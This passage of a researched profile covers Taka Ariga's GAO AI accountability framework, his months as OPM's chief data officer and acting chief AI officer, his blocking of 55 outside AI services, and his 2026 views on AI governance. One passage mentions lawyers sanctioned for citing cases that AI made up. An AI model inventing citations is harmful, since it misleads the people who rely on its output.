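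The framework also came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Most of its practices still make sense for chatbots, including those on human supervision and keeping records, but others are harder to apply. For example, the framework calls for performance measures that are precise, consistent and reproducible. These are easier to devise for a model that labels claims as suspicious or not than for one that writes paragraphs, which can be good or bad in many ways.

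Ariga's answer to Peters is the main evidence of how widely auditors had taken up the framework by 2023, but it is limited because the notes don't include the names of the audits or the other oversight bodies. In his written statement, he mentioned two GAO reviews in progress, one on agencies' AI efforts and plans, which GAO expected to publish that fall, and one on AI at the Department of Homeland Security, due in early 2024. Two New York State auditors attended the forum, but that is weaker evidence of adoption than using the framework in an audit. Ariga said in January 2024 that the GAO lab's own AI projects followed the framework's principles.

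GAO's framework also had a competitor in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which had come out earlier in 2023. Parker told the senators that every federal agency should have to use NIST's. An agency could follow both, and GAO's has the advantage of procedures written for auditors. Parker also wanted every agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Eight months later, OPM advertised for one.

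## What did he do at OPM, and what has he done since leaving?

Ariga became OPM's chief data officer in September 2024 and took on the duties of chief AI officer within a few months. He had left by June 9, 2025, after at most about nine months. By his own account, he blocked 55 outside AI services that staff were using and helped run a small group that could hold up risky projects. OPM published plenty of rules and hiring guidance around this time, but it is hard to find a finished AI tool he was responsible for. He now advises clients on AI through his company, Sol Imagination.

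### The data post

On Friday, September 20, CDO Magazine's *Taka Ariga Named CDO at US Office of Personnel Management* (2024) reported his appointment and quoted a LinkedIn post he wrote on his first day. MeriTalk reported that he started on a Monday, so the date was probably September 9 or 16. His predecessor, Ted Kaouk, had been chief data officer since October 2021 and left for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. *Cynthia Clinton-Brown*, an undated page from the government's Chief Data Officers (CDO) Council, lists her as OPM's acting chief data officer. She probably filled the nine-month gap between Kaouk and Ariga.

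Ariga led OPM's Human Capital Data Management and Modernization Directorate, which was about four years old. The directorate handled data about employees, or "human capital" in government terms, at OPM and across the government. It also wrote OPM's policies on sharing AI code and data.

AI depends on this work. If one department counts an employee who transfers to another agency as having quit and a second department doesn't, the government's count of people who quit will be wrong. Any model trained on those records to predict who might quit next will be wrong too.

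Ariga called human capital "a new domain for me" in *New OPM CDO Taka Ariga Shares Approach to Human Capital, AI*, a GovCIO Media & Research interview from his first weeks at OPM. He praised the agency's focus on data governance that would make the quality of its records verifiable, and said it was developing "logical (not fantastical)" uses of AI. He wanted to improve hiring, create better career paths for technical staff and help other agencies recruit. He acknowledged that most of this was already under way when he arrived.

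### Was he only the acting chief AI officer?

In January 2024, OPM advertised for a chief data officer who would also serve as chief AI officer. A few months later, it advertised for a separate chief AI officer, with applications due by June 4.

According to OPM's announcement, the new officer would advise the agency's leaders on AI, set up oversight, track every AI project and develop infrastructure and training. The officer would also coordinate the use of AI in personnel work across the government. OPM seems to have wanted a manager more than an engineer, since it required experience leading AI or data governance by consensus but listed experience with machine learning or large language models only as "desired".

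In September 2024, OPM still had no full-time chief AI officer. In its compliance plan for a White House budget office memo on AI, OPM (2024) wrote that its chief information officer had been acting in the role since December 4, 2023, and that a full-time officer, "when hired", would report to the chief data officer. Ariga, who joined OPM as chief data officer, was therefore due to supervise the chief AI officer, but he then took on that role himself.

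He must have become OPM's chief AI officer between that plan and January 10, 2025. By then OrangeSlices AI, a site for government contractors, had posted a short notice titled *OPM names Taka Ariga Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*. GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Navigates AI Governance Through People*, an undated interview, calls him "Acting CAIO". The notice and later biographies, including INSA's, leave out "acting".

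I infer that he was probably acting chief AI officer the whole time. OPM may have made him permanent after the interview, but I would expect an announcement, and these sources contain none. The title in the OrangeSlices notice comes from a profile, and people often drop "acting" from their own titles.

The title doesn't say much about how much power he had, since an acting official normally does the same work.

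### From judging AI programs to running one

Ariga's framework at GAO helped auditors decide whether another agency had managed its AI properly. At OPM, he had to decide whether a project could go ahead, often with incomplete evidence, and he could expect auditors to ask about his decisions later.

OPM's compliance plan shows what this involved. Suppose an office wants software that picks out promising job applications:

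1. The office describes the software's purpose, its likely benefits and risks, who will use it and what data it needs.
2. Three officials, from the legal, privacy and diversity offices, advise the chief AI officer on whether it could affect people's rights or safety.
3. An advisory group, which the chief AI officer chairs, reviews the idea. If it approves, developers build something they can test.
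4. The AI Governance Board, under OPM's deputy director, decides whether to allow a pilot. The chief AI officer is vice chair.
5. Both bodies review the software again before staff start using it, and every year until OPM retires it.

The chief AI officer also had the final say on whether a project could skip any of the minimum safeguards for AI that affects rights or safety, though OPM hadn't yet found a project that needed such a waiver. Because the same official was supposed to promote AI, independent verification would be useful. OPM listed "independent audits" among its controls but didn't explain who would carry them out.

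Ariga probably had little to do with designing this process. OPM issued the plan the month he arrived, and a working group under the chief information officer had led the work. He described his own changes in the February 2026 Pondering AI interview.

### The 55 services

Ariga said that when he joined OPM, he knew employees were using outside services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, but not how many. He and the IT staff scanned the agency's network traffic and found 55 of these services, a number he called "shocking". They blocked them all, which he said "did not make a lot of friends for me", and quickly set up an internal alternative where staff could experiment.

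Blocking everything was crude but defensible. OPM holds personnel records on a huge number of people, and it can't retrieve a performance review once somebody has pasted it into an outside chatbot. The figure of 55 counts services rather than users or documents, so it doesn't show how much sensitive information had left. A network block also doesn't cover personal phones. Ariga described a "speakeasy" culture in which colleagues would offer to show him the AI on their phones if he told nobody. He didn't say at which agency this happened.

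He also changed how quickly officials made decisions. In a typical agency, he said, a risk committee meets for an hour a month, and AI gets five minutes at best. OPM's AI Governance Board had to meet only twice a year. He described a smaller group that met biweekly, followed a "two pizza rule" (two pizzas could feed everyone) and could order changes or stop a project that lacked the right tests. This may have been the advisory group in the compliance plan, but he didn't name it.

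He wanted lawyers and procurement staff in the group as well as technical people, and a union representative if a project affected jobs. Developers would then hear about a legal problem before they had built the whole system. This seems like a real improvement on five minutes a month, but he gave no figures on how many projects the group reviewed, stopped or sped up.

### What OPM got done

The evidence is best on hiring. In a November 12, 2024 fact sheet, OPM (2024) highlighted an "AI Talent Surge" that included a large government-wide drive to hire data scientists. OPM had also given agencies the authority to hire some AI specialists directly, published a list of skills for AI jobs and developed basic AI training. These efforts fit Ariga's stated plans, but much of the work predates him and a government task force led the hiring drive, so he can take at most some credit for continuing the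 work.

There is much less evidence on AI tools. OPM's compliance plan doesn't describe any AI project that employees were already using. Ariga told Pondering AI that OPM was "trying to develop" a tool to streamline federal hiring, but he didn't say that OPM finished it. He said no vendor sold such a tool, so it might make sense for an agency to build its own, and he hoped other agencies and perhaps state governments would copy it.

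Ariga spent nine months at OPM, a short time to build anything in government, so he can't be faulted much for not finishing a tool. But without one, his record there depends mostly on his own account of the decisions he made.

### His departure and what OPM did next

Ariga was at OPM around the start of January 2025 and had left by June 9, but none of these sources gives the exact date. He later spoke to GovCIO Media about his move to private industry and gave advice to federal employees facing career uncertainty. Neither the published summary nor the other sources explain why he left.

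It is also unclear who first replaced Ariga. By September 2025, Perryn Ashmore was acting chief AI officer, according to OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). He had also become acting chief information officer when Greg Hogan left that post, according to FedScoop's *OPM CIO Greg Hogan has left the role*. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* still listed Ashmore in October 2026, but noted that his LinkedIn page gave a different job, in enterprise learning.

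OPM now runs AI from the chief information officer's office instead of the data directorate, and OPM's director chairs the AI Governance Board, which meets at least quarterly. The agency has given generative AI assistants to all its "knowledge workers". This is mostly consistent with the ban on 55 services, because OPM chose the assistants itself and still forbids staff from uploading sensitive data to public models. Ariga had also argued for giving people a safe alternative.

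The bigger change is in who builds the tools. OPM's *AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) says the agency did no in-house AI research and development and was innovating with vendors' products. But it was building internal chatbots on Microsoft's cloud and using AI to categorize job descriptions. OPM rated itself between "Developing" and "Maturing" on a Microsoft scale for responsible AI, and said high-impact systems undergo independent evaluations.

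In March 2026, FedScoop reported that OPM had dropped Anthropic's Claude from its AI inventory after President Trump banned the company's services across the government. OPM added xAI's Grok, which staff were already using, and Codex, which CDO Magazine reported was still in testing. A spokeswoman said the additions were unrelated to Claude's removal. In May, according to OPM's *News Releases*, the agency widened access to USA Class, an AI tool meant to streamline hiring. Ariga had wanted something similar, but nothing in these sources connects USA Class to his project.

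### Sol Imagination and his views in 2026

According to INSA's biography, Sol Imagination helps public and private organizations apply data to policy, regulatory, legislative, risk and operational problems. This is similar to Ariga's work before 2019. The biography names no clients or results, so there is no way to judge how well the business is doing. Ariga also gives interviews, including one for *How AI is reshaping government*, a podcast episode from the law firm Hogan Lovells.

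He mainly argues that agencies should redesign their work before adding AI to it. He told Pondering AI that an old process may have been defective to begin with, in which case automating it won't fix much. His example was GAO's audit reports, where staff spend months on the text, graphics and quality checks for a PDF that most people will never read. He would rather offer the findings through a chatbot and treat the PDF as secondary.

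I think this is half right. A chatbot could help someone who wants one fact from a long report. But an agency that GAO has criticized needs to know exactly what GAO found, and Ariga himself warns that AI may give one answer on Monday and another on Thursday. GAO would still need a fixed text that people can cite and dispute, and much of the slow work goes into getting that text right.

He is also impatient with prototypes. Describing an internal study at GAO, he said "the short answer was one", which most naturally means that the agency could turn only one prototype at a time into a product and scale it up. Having 30 or 50 prototypes was therefore probably wasteful. Before starting one, he would ask how many people it would help and who would maintain it. This test is useful, and it helps explain why so few of his own lab's projects had reached regular use by the time he left.

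Ariga said middle managers matter most to AI adoption because they control workflows and influence employees directly, according to EIN Presswire's *Taka Ariga Says Government Must Reimagine AI, Not Just Automate Old Systems* (2026), a press release for his CAIO Connect interview. This is plausible because a manager who still demands the old weekly report can cancel out any time that AI saves. His views on middle managers are available only in paraphrase. The episode's page, CAIO Connect's *95% of Organizations Are Failing at AI*, has only a short description and doesn't mention managers.

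In the press release, he also calls for humans to stay involved in critical decisions. He took a more complicated position on Pondering AI, where he said a "human in the loop" is meaningless if that person doesn't understand that AI's answers are probabilistic. He pointed to lawyers whom judges had punished for citing, without checking, cases that AI made up. In cybersecurity, he would let software block an attack without waiting for approval, because a person might be too slow, but he wants policymaking to stay deliberate and slow.

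AI agents make human oversight harder because they can take many steps before anyone checks them. Ariga asked whether "the loops even exist" in that case. He proposed mapping the workflow first and then choosing where oversight belongs, and he was comfortable with one AI system checking another. That could catch some mistakes, but similar models may miss the same errors, so it is a weak substitute for a person in decisions about someone's benefits or job.

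### Does this fit his case for independent checks?

Ariga now says that governance should speed up adoption. He argues that early reviews prevent expensive rework, which is probably true of a project with a fixable flaw. But governance is sometimes supposed to slow people down, and his argument is less true of a project that an agency should abandon, or of an employee who has just lost access to ChatGPT.

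In 2021, Ariga stressed independent verification. On Pondering AI, he hardly mentioned it and talked much more about an agency's own controls: curated data, citations, records of prompts and answers, user feedback and a review group with real power. These are good practices, and several could have come from GAO's framework, but most are checks by the organization that wants the system to work.

The two positions are compatible, because an outside auditor can later test a project that a fast internal group approved, provided the group kept good records. Ariga said his group at OPM was comfortable deciding without complete information, which makes a later check more important. His change of emphasis may reflect his change of job, because an official who runs an AI program spends most of the day on internal controls.

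He also has a commercial interest now. He told Pondering AI that he advises clients to see governance as "accelerating to innovation", and organizations that want to adopt AI will prefer this to a warning that governance may stop them. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and he already favored practical AI projects when he arrived at OPM. But if he helps a client design an AI system or its controls, someone else should do the independent verification.
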